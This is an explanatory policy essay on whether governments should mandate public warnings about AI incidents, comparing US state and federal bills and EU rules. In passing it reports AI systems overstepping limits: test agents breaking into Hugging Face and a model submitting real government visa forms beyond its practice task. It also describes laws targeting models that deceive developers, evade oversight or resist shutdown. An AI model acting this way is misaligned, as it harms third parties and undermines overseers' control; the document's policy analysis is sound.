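# Whether governments should mandate public warnings about serious AI incidents

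## What a public warning is and what a law could require

A public warning is an urgent message that tells people in danger what the danger is and what to do about it. Governments issue warnings about floods, hurricanes, chemical spills and nuclear plant accidents. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) estimates that officials and others in the United States issue at least one a day, usually to a few dozen people. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to cause damage that their makers did not intend. A law requiring public warnings about these systems would have to specify who sends the warning, to whom, how fast and on what evidence.

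The United States has no broad rule that obliges AI developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour, deceptive conduct or alarming new capabilities before these cause concrete harm, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA carried on September 16, 2026. Existing duties cover particular kinds of damage. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if it judges the incident material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify individuals when a breach exposes certain personal information. A company that finds alarming behaviour in its own tests, with no breach, no investor impact and no injured consumer, may have no clear duty to publish anything.

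Pressure to close that gap has grown since July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In October a new White House task force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, it then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. Bills on the subject are still pending in Congress. In an exit poll after the November elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Still, the shape of any federal effort is unclear and states may move faster, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. New York and Illinois have already followed California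 in adopting laws on the most capable AI models. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential.

### Telling officials, telling anyone, telling people at risk

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives the example of an AI system accidentally deleting all of a company's code.

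A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one in October 2026. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had stayed secure.

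Anthropic told the government about the episode in an *incident report*, which goes to officials and which the public may never see. It also published the story, which is *public disclosure*. Anyone can find information disclosed this way, but nobody sends it to the people at risk. A *user notice* goes from a company to the customers an incident affects. A chatbot company would send one if a breach exposed its customers' conversations.

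A *public warning* goes to people at risk, whether or not they are anyone's customers, and includes a *protective action*, something they can do to reduce the harm. If an AI agent got into the controls of a city's water plant and the mayor texted residents to stop drinking tap water, that text would be a public warning about an AI incident. A blog post about the same break-in could be prompt, honest and complete but fail to warn residents, because they might not read it until the next day. The visa episode didn't call for a public warning because there was nothing for the public to do.

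Researchers and lawmakers disagree about whether near misses belong in the definition of an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, counts only events that led to harm, and that the European Union's AI Act largely does the same. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes "near harm". California's law mostly covers actual harm, but it also covers cases where a model deceives its developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe.

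The definition of an incident matters because a statute usually uses it as the *trigger*, the condition that obliges someone to report or to warn. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI is at all similar, a reporting rule that ignores near misses would leave out most of the cases engineers could learn from. But a rule that required a public warning for every near miss would send people too many messages they could not use. A public warning therefore needs a much higher trigger than an incident report.

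### The six steps of a warning

For any warning to work, someone has to detect a hazard, verify it, decide to warn and issue the message, and then people have to receive the message and act on it. This sequence condenses Mileti and Sorensen's conclusions from more than 200 studies of warning systems and how people respond to them.

Detection can be routine, as with river gauges, or depend on luck, as when a passer-by notices a truck leaking chemicals. Much of the routine monitoring of AI happens inside companies, where automated filters screen a model's inputs and outputs, and slower programs review the exchanges that the filters flag. These monitors miss many problems. An analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that humans rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of them.

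Verification means working out from the signal when and where the harm will arrive, how large and how likely it is, and what it will do. Warnings often stall at this stage. Mileti and Sorensen found that scientists and technicians had delayed telling emergency managers about a risk for fear of being wrong, and had sometimes used terms the managers could not follow.

Someone must then decide whether the public needs to know. Mileti and Sorensen call this one of the least understood parts of the warning process. Past emergencies do not show whether one person or a committee decides better, only that everyone should know beforehand who will decide. Those deciding fear embarrassment, needless disruption and public panic, although the same review counts panic among the myths that field studies contradict. Delay is sometimes reasonable because an extra hour can confirm or rule out the threat, but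 it can also kill people.

ISO's *Security and resilience* (2022), an international guideline on public warning, recommends that warnings tell people what safety actions to take. Mileti and Sorensen say a warning should also include the location of the risk, a credible source and a tone of certainty. They advise repeating it through several channels because people seldom believe a single warning.

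Even then, people have to hear the message, understand it, believe it and conclude that it applies to them, and some fail to do so at each step. The rest tend to check with others before they act. Researchers call this milling, and according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), it helps explain the delay between alert and action. Some people decide to act but find they lack the means. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), in its definition of *early warning system*, says that a failure in one component can cause the whole system to fail.

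A legal duty to warn governs only part of this chain. It has the most control over the decision and the message, because a statute can name who decides, replace judgement with a trigger, set a deadline, and prescribe the wording and the channel. It has less control over detection and verification. Lawmakers can require monitoring, but a duty that begins when a company "knows" of a danger also gives the company a reason not to find out. Similarly, Wei and Heim note that firms may deliberately keep fewer incident records if they expect those records to surface in litigation. For the last two steps, governments can build better channels and test clearer wording, but no statute can make people believe a warning, so full compliance with a duty to warn could still protect nobody.

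### Why many AI hazards are hard to see

Mileti and Sorensen remark that it can be difficult to issue a flood warning on a sunny day, when nothing in the surroundings hints at a flood. Many AI hazards are of this sort. A hospital whose records an AI agent has quietly altered looks, from the waiting room, like any other hospital. There is nothing to see or smell, and so the neighbour who would report a chemical leak has nothing to report. (Some AI harms are plain enough. The company that lost its code presumably noticed.)

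Harm can also be spread so thinly that no victim recognises it. If a popular chatbot gave a million people slightly wrong advice about a medicine, each would see at most one ordinary mistake. Sidhu and colleagues note that the companies that build and run AI systems may be unable to detect such incidents, and that finding them then depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Their paper also describes signals scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and application makers, none of whom can see them all.

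The cause, too, may stay uncertain for days or longer. Under the European Commission's template for incident reports, the first report needs to give only the likely cause, and the final report gives the definitive one. Wei and Heim suggest a similar phased design for severe AI incidents, in which a company sends a quick first notice and amends it later, because the systems are complex and investigation takes time. A warning cannot always wait for the investigation, and it does not always need to, since the right protective action may not depend on the cause. For example, residents should stop drinking the water whether the intruder at the plant was an AI agent, a human criminal or both.

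These hazards are invisible, which strengthens the case for warning people, since they cannot protect themselves from something they have no way of noticing. It also makes a warning harder to act on, because people look for confirmation and will see a normal street outside.

### Three kinds of mandate

One possible law would require officials to warn the public once they know of a serious danger. At present, they mostly have discretion over whether to do so. In nuclear accidents, according to Mileti and Peek (2000), the organisation that first learns of an emergency must choose whom else to involve, and emergency managers then judge whether the risk warrants a warning, how to send it and what protective action to recommend. A mandate would settle in advance whether to warn, by defining a trigger. But officials who never hear of an incident would have no duty to warn. Wei and Heim observe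 that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might reflect badly on them, and a duty that starts with knowledge could make that worse.

A law could instead require companies to notify their users or the public directly. This should be quick, because the company is often the first to know, and state data breach laws already work this way. But notifying only users could miss people in danger, since an agent that escapes its developer's control may harm people who have never used the developer's products. Companies also have an incentive to understate incidents to protect their reputations.

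Current American proposals mostly have companies report to officials, who may then warn the public. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) would report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, and the department would notify congressional leaders of the most serious ones within 48 hours. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* also mentions sharing with intelligence agencies and law enforcement, but no step to inform the public.

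Such reporting can help even without a public warning. Wei and Heim cite a finding that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practices. But much depends on which incidents companies must report. Some states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, so companies kept quiet even when the thieves had also taken the key. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a similar gap in a pending House bill, which would exclude incidents during structured testing even though the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test.

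Lawmakers could combine these duties, since reports from companies would give officials the knowledge that a duty to warn requires. But reports become less candid as the consequences of reporting grow. The best-known confidential reporting system, which covers American aviation, has collected more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it but does not regulate airlines, and the regulator, with certain exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Even this model has been hard to copy, and a railway version attracted only 23 of some 800 companies. If any AI incident report could lead to a public warning the same day, companies would have a strong motive to interpret narrowly which incidents they must report.

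### The main positions

Some hold that people who bear a risk have a right to be told about it. They should be able to decide what to do, and they cannot if only a company and a regulator know the risk exists. They also think a false alarm, meaning a warning of a danger that does not exist or does not arrive, usually does less harm than failing to warn people who are then injured.

Others prefer that companies report incidents confidentially and officials decide when to tell the public. They expect companies to report more fully if they don't fear punishment or headlines, and they worry that publicizing an unfixed weakness would help attackers. This arrangement depends on officials being willing to warn the public.

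There is also a case for leaving disclosure voluntary and relying on lawsuits and the press to punish concealment. Developers understand their own systems best, and Anthropic came forward about the visa forms. But lawsuits usually follow the injury, and manufacturers have often used confidential settlements and protective orders to keep product defects from the public.

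## United States laws on reporting AI incidents to officials

California was the first state to require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have followed, and several bills in Congress would create a similar requirement nationwide. All of these laws and bills direct the reports to officials, who largely decide whether anyone else finds out.

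### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which California defines as those that have trained an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started to. In late January 2026 the only publicly known examples were OpenAI and xAI, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. These companies must report any "critical safety incident", and there are four kinds:

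- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and this leads to death, injury or, in LawAI's account, loss of property.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception that a test was meant to provoke doesn't count.

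A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

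These definitions leave out a lot. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that a model that killed hundreds of people in separate events might not either. A cyberattack directed by a person does not qualify, however large. WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law, said when the governor signed it that attackers had already used AI against a municipal water utility. If a criminal in California used a model this way and forty people fell ill, the model's developer would probably not have to report it.

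The statute's reporting section, which CounselStack reproduces, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

The 24-hour rule is the closest SB 53 comes to a warning system, but it covers only critical safety incidents, and most kinds of event qualify only after someone has been harmed. In discussing when employees could report a breach of the rule, LawAI concludes that the rule will usually apply only after some harm has occurred and more is imminent. If a company discovered that its model had gained access to a water plant's controls but had not yet changed anything, the deadline might not start to run until contaminated water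 had harmed someone, unless the model had deceived the company along the way.

Reports also don't have to include much. The developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally at the time. The report need not say who is in danger, where they are or what they could do about it, so an official who wanted to warn them would have to contact the company first.

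### The warning centre down the hall

The Office of Emergency Services also runs the California State Warning Center. The centre has staff on duty day and night to identify threats and alert every level of government, according to the California Senate Governmental Organization Committee's *Building Resilience* (2023), a briefing for a hearing on wildfires. AI incident reports therefore go to an agency with experience in issuing warnings.

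The reporting section of California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports, but not to pass them to its warning centre or to warn anyone. The section doesn't forbid these steps either, and the office could presumably hand a report to the centre within minutes.

In California, however, local governments usually issue public warnings. The committee's briefing describes keeping the public informed about disasters, including technological ones, as an inherent responsibility of local government. SB 53 lets the office or the Attorney General send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law does not list cities or counties as recipients. A developer might tell local police under the 24-hour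 rule, but local officials have no assured way of learning about less urgent incidents.

Journalists and residents can't get the reports by request because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets anyone request state documents. According to CalMatters, even the copies sent to lawmakers and the governor may be redacted to protect what companies call trade secrets. This kind of exemption lets the office refuse requests but doesn't stop it from publishing information on its own initiative.

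The office must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the State of California lists the first as due on January 1, 2027. The information must be "anonymized and aggregated", so the public will not learn which models were involved. If a model injured people in February 2027, the incident might first appear in an official document in January 2028, counted in a total.

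Another provision could leave California with no reports. The office may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least about as strict, even if it does not require reports to California.

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that they believe a company has hidden an incident. But LawAI notes that the fine for retaliating is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

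### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. The act now shares many definitions with California's law, but its ordinary reporting deadline is much shorter. Illinois adopted New York's deadlines in July 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
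|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Ordinary report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

New York's 72-hour reporting period also starts at a different point. It begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its determination. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones, and people hurt in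 an incident cannot sue under the law. The new office that receives the reports can also fine developers, but only $1,000 a day, for failing to file a statement of who owns and runs the company or failing to correct false information.

The new office must produce its own anonymised report from January 2028. It may also write rules that require developers to publish more, including information about an incident after it has happened. The office could therefore create a duty of public disclosure without another vote in the legislature. That duty would still fall short of a warning, since the wording refers to publishing information after an incident. The office has not yet begun work.

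Under Illinois's law, as under California's, an emergency management agency will receive the reports. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the law's main novelty as a yearly independent audit of each large developer's safety practices, with a redacted summary for the public. WTOP reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market and hope that this amounts to a national standard.

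### The federal AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran's bill, H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is the closest federal counterpart to these laws and would cover far more. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models are risky enough to cover. Their developers would have to report a model that tries to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access. They would also have to report thefts of model weights, and attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success.

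Developers would also have to report some capabilities even if nothing had gone wrong, such as a model's ability to materially help people attack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon. Another example is a model that shows, unprompted, that it can automate AI research in ways that could seriously affect national security or public safety. Near misses would count if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented it, such as the user's lack of skill or intent. Behaviour that testers deliberately provoked would be exempt only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not suggest that it would act the same way in production.

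Federal officials could therefore learn of a danger well before anyone was hurt, when a warning would do the most good. But most of these reports would not call for a public warning. If a laboratory told the Commerce Department that its newest model might help someone make a nerve agent, ordinary people could do nothing with the news. Lawmakers who wanted a duty to warn would need a narrower trigger than this list, and the bill already contains a plausible one, a report that "presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm".

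A bill in Congress would give AI developers seven days to report after they know, or reasonably believe, that a reportable incident has occurred. The Secretary would have to require faster reports where the risk is imminent or ongoing, but the bill doesn't set a deadline in hours. The department would then have 48 hours to inform the Speaker of the House, the House minority leader, the Senate's two party leaders and the chairs of six committees. These ten people could therefore learn of an incident nine days after the company did. The Gladewater Mirror reported that Moran presented the bill as a way to get the government the information it needs to act quickly.

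### Would the bill allow a warning?

H.R. 9477 would exempt incident reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from any state or local law that requires officials to release records. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments could not use the information to regulate or penalise that company, except to enforce the reporting duty.

The records exemption and the limits on using reports probably don't bar the Secretary from warning the public. The exemption blocks outside requests for records but doesn't prevent the Secretary from speaking. The limits cannot stop the Secretary or any other agency from using the information "to respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. Telling people to stop using a compromised service would be an ordinary way to mitigate such a risk, so the law is most naturally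 read to allow a warning.

The bill also requires the Secretary to write procedures that protect sensitive and security-relevant information from unauthorised disclosure, and the public-safety exception does not cover those procedures. A cautious lawyer might delay a warning while checking whether they allowed it. The department could share reports with "other agencies", but the bill uses a federal definition of "agency", so it is unclear how a county emergency manager would see one. Congress could resolve both points by adding a sentence or two to the bill.

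The larger gap is that the bill would not require anyone to warn the public. Once the ten congressional figures had been told of an urgent report, the bill would set no further deadline for officials to act on it. A company that failed to file a report could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million, with each further day counting as a separate offence.

### Where Congress stands

The U.S. House of Representatives received H.R. 9477 on June 25, 2026, and the official record lists no later version. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control Congress and may take up AI rules, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary and relies mainly on internal and external auditors.

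Moran also co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with Representative Ted Lieu. It would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order them to slow or shut down a model. Possible triggers include a model that evades a shutdown order or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). These thresholds are far lower than California's. Users would notice if their model was shut down but would not necessarily learn why, and people who had never used it might notice nothing.

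Three other proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks and report safety incidents, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders.

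*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three and mentions no duty to tell the public about an incident. Politico's and Broadband Breakfast's accounts of the AI Kill Switch Act don't mention one either. News summaries can miss a clause, but it would be odd for all of them to miss a duty to warn the public. In September, ten House members from both parties pressed their leaders for action on AI. One bill they singled out does require public reporting, but on training data and algorithms, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*.

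The bills' effect on state law may matter as much. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including incident reporting, which might have ruled out a state duty to warn. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three proposals would now override stronger state laws, so California or New York could still go further than Congress.

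### Do companies report more when reports stay private?

The main argument for this confidentiality is that companies report more fully when they don't fear the consequences. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely succeed at both helping engineers learn from incidents and holding companies to account. For example, the threat of fines could discourage people from using a voluntary system that sent its reports straight to a regulator. Wei and Heim suggest the two aims may need separate systems.

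American aviation is the best evidence for this view. NASA runs a confidential reporting system, and the Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, technicians and others.

But these programmes take reports from individual workers, and a pilot who admits a mistake has a good chance of avoiding punishment in return. A company reporting under SB 53, by contrast, must do so or face a fine. In a mandatory system, confidentiality probably affects how frank a report is more than whether a company files one. Frankness still matters because the company investigates the incident and writes the report itself.

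The railway version weakens the argument, because it also offered confidentiality and only 23 companies joined. Apparently a promise of confidentiality is not enough on its own, though it may still have helped. Nobody knows how many railways would have joined a scheme that published everything, and it could be fewer than 23. The railway case seems to show that lawmakers who want AI incident reports should require them, as the three states have done, rather than rely on confidentiality to encourage them.

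Officials can also protect whoever files a report without hiding the danger. Wei and Heim treat the reporter's anonymity as one design choice and what officials do with the information as another. An aviation office could withhold a pilot's name and still tell every airline about a confusing runway sign. This is harder with frontier AI because there are so few developers that almost any description detailed enough to be useful would identify one of them. California's yearly report can therefore protect their identities only by being vague.

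Publicity may also make companies safer. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. It also cites a case in which AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made them public. Both examples support publishing records to pressure companies to improve. They don't show that publicity would warn anyone in time, since a miner can't learn from a financial filing whether the tunnel he is about to enter is safe.

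### What companies disclose on their own

Critics argue that under secrecy, people find out about an incident only if an official or the company chooses to tell them. Ten House members made a similar point when they wrote that voluntary self-reporting was not enough to protect infrastructure, banks and public systems. Stanford researchers who studied 13 AI companies found that only three regularly produced incident reports, according to CalMatters.

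*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026, *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*) is the most direct test so far of what companies tell investors about AI incidents. It began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, of which 307 could be matched to 21 companies listed in the United States. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three-quarters of the matches. For each matched incident, Chincholikar and Chawla searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over the next 12 months.

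The researchers found that companies had disclosed seven of the 307 incidents. In four cases the company described the incident itself, and in three it mentioned only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence. For another 278 incidents, the filings contained general language about the same kind of technology or harm, but only 84 of those passages matched both. For example, a company might warn that AI products can produce harmful content without mentioning that one of its own had just done so. The researchers found nothing related to the remaining 22 incidents.

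The seven disclosed incidents mostly involved large sums or legal trouble. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring charge connected to Cruise, its self-driving car company. Companies mentioned the others, at General Motors, Meta and Tesla, mainly in connection with lawsuits and investigations. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI. They disclosed two of the 42 incidents the researchers rated severe. Seven cases are too few to show whether severity affects disclosure.

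The 97.7% nondisclosure figure does not show that companies kept incidents secret, because the AI Incident Database draws on media reports and all 307 incidents were already public. Chincholikar and Chawla also did not search company blogs, press releases or earnings calls, where some incidents may have appeared. Companies must tell investors only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and the researchers stress that they found no evidence of unlawful nondisclosure. They excluded another 243 incidents because the companies involved were private.

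Within those limits the result looks solid. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found nothing that their searches had missed. The undisclosed share stayed at or above 92.5% when they varied the time window and removed the largest companies. Investors have a legal right to important news about a company, but people who live near a hazard do not, and companies seem unlikely to volunteer more to them than to investors.

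Allmendinger and colleagues studied a larger set of 1,901 incidents and asked the easier question of whether the company had ever disclosed that general type of risk, before the incident or in its next filing. For half of the incidents, it had not. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Filings covered the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to the news and information people rely on, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed a risk that matched an incident in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. It had not disclosed one that matched the changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%.

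Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because a harm spread across society leaves no single victim who can hold the company to account, so it rarely costs the company money. They suggest requiring companies to disclose risks to the people their systems affect even when those risks cost the company nothing. Failing that, public authorities could penalise companies for such harms, which would give investors a reason to care about them.

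## European Union and Chinese rules on warning the public

Under the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use, incident reports go to officials, as they do under the American laws. But European officials can order a company to warn people, and since September 2026 another EU law has required makers of software and connected devices to tell users about serious security problems. China gives the main role to the state, and its emergency law requires local governments to issue public warnings. Most Chinese documents on AI emergencies, however, are still advisory.

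### What companies must report under the AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents. A provider is usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, scores people's credit or performs safety functions in water and power networks.

A provider must report a "serious incident". DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives the Act's definition, an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to any of these:

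- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider must report even a single death or case of unlawful discrimination, but not a near miss. If engineers stopped an AI system just before it put a dangerous dose of chlorine into a town's water, the provider would not have to report it.

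According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. It must do so within 15 days of when the provider, or the organisation using the system, learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or for unlawful conduct that harms people across several EU countries. After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities.

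The European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidance on these rules in September 2025. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives the aims of reporting as detecting risks early, holding companies to account, enabling quick action and building public trust. The draft defines indirect harm broadly. If software misreads a medical scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the draft treats the software as an indirect cause of the patient's injury. (In practice the maker would usually report that case under medical device law, because under Article 73 makers of AI medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights.) The draft treats misuse more narrowly, counting harm only if people used the system as intended or in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

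Industry has widely criticized terms such as "serious" as vague, according to DLA Piper. The Act required the Commission to publish the guidance by August 2025. That November, after the consultation on the draft had closed, the Commission still described the guidance as under preparation.

### When the duty starts

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies as sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys.

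The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change the date for Article 73, which is in a later chapter. However, it postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and without them it is hard to say who must report. Its provision on systems already on the market probably matters more. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed dates, the Act will apply to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A company that began selling a hiring tool in 2026 could therefore argue that it need not report anything until it redesigns the tool after December 2027. That seems to be the natural reading, and it would mean that hardly any company has to file an Article 73 report today. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

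Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which the postponement does not affect. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the voluntary code of practice that these companies can follow to meet it. Under the code, they report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The duty would cover some of the most alarming cases, such as a general-purpose AI agent getting into the controls of a water plant. Article 73 would probably not apply in that case, since nobody had sold the agent for use in water plants.

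### What officials can or must tell the public

Article 73 does not require anyone to inform the public. The national authority that receives a report must notify the Commission immediately and, within seven days, take "appropriate measures" under the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU's general law on unsafe products (EUR-Lex, 2024).

Under that regulation, an authority that finds a product liable to endanger its users must require the company to fix the problem. It can tell the company to recall the product and alert the public, or in some cases to alert the users at risk immediately. The authority has to make sure the public is informed only if the company fails to act or the danger persists, and it must then also have the product withdrawn or restricted.

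The regulation also requires authorities to publish any information relevant to protecting end users. This is weaker than a full duty to warn, because the authorities decide what is relevant and must respect commercial secrecy. The term "end users" may also exclude many of the people at risk. The end user of a hospital's diagnostic software is arguably the doctor, so the patient might never hear that it had a fault.

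An authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to comment before taking a measure against it, but it can skip this step if health or safety makes the matter urgent. Even then, if the provider and the authority each used all the time Article 73 allows, official action might not begin until nine days after the provider learned of damage to a power grid, or 22 days after it learned of a serious injury. Officials can act sooner, and in an emergency they presumably would. Most could also warn people across a whole area through their country's phone alert system, although Article 73 does not connect incident reports to it.

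The Omnibus strengthens the European Commission's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office will have sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It will also receive serious incident reports about these systems. If a company ignores a corrective order, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. Corrective orders can require a company to alert the public, so a large chatbot company that refused to do so could face substantial penalties.

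### Two cybersecurity laws that go further

The NIS2 directive applies to operators of important services, including energy, transport, health care and water, and to cloud and data centre companies. Member states had to write it into national law by October 17, 2024. DLA Piper points out that what matters under NIS2 is whether an essential service has been compromised, whatever the technological cause. A water utility would therefore have to report a break-in by an AI agent just as it would one by a human hacker, even if nobody yet knew which it was.

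The utility would have to send the national cybersecurity team an "early warning" within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The early warning goes only to officials. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or considerable damage to other people, so some near misses count.

The directive, as published on EUR-Lex, also requires operators to notify customers "where appropriate" of incidents likely to disrupt the service. If a significant cyber threat could affect customers, the operator must tell them what they can do about it, but must explain the threat itself only where appropriate. A customer might therefore be told to disconnect a device without being told why. People often check a warning before they act on it, so an unexplained instruction is likely to work badly. The introductory text, in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, puts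 more weight on explaining the threat when it is likely to materialise.

NIS2 also lets officials inform the wider public, or require the operator to do so, when public awareness is necessary to prevent a significant incident or deal with an ongoing one, or when disclosure is otherwise in the public interest. They must consult the operator first. Officials can therefore warn people before any harm occurs, but they don't have to, and the provision doesn't require them to explain a decision not to warn the public.

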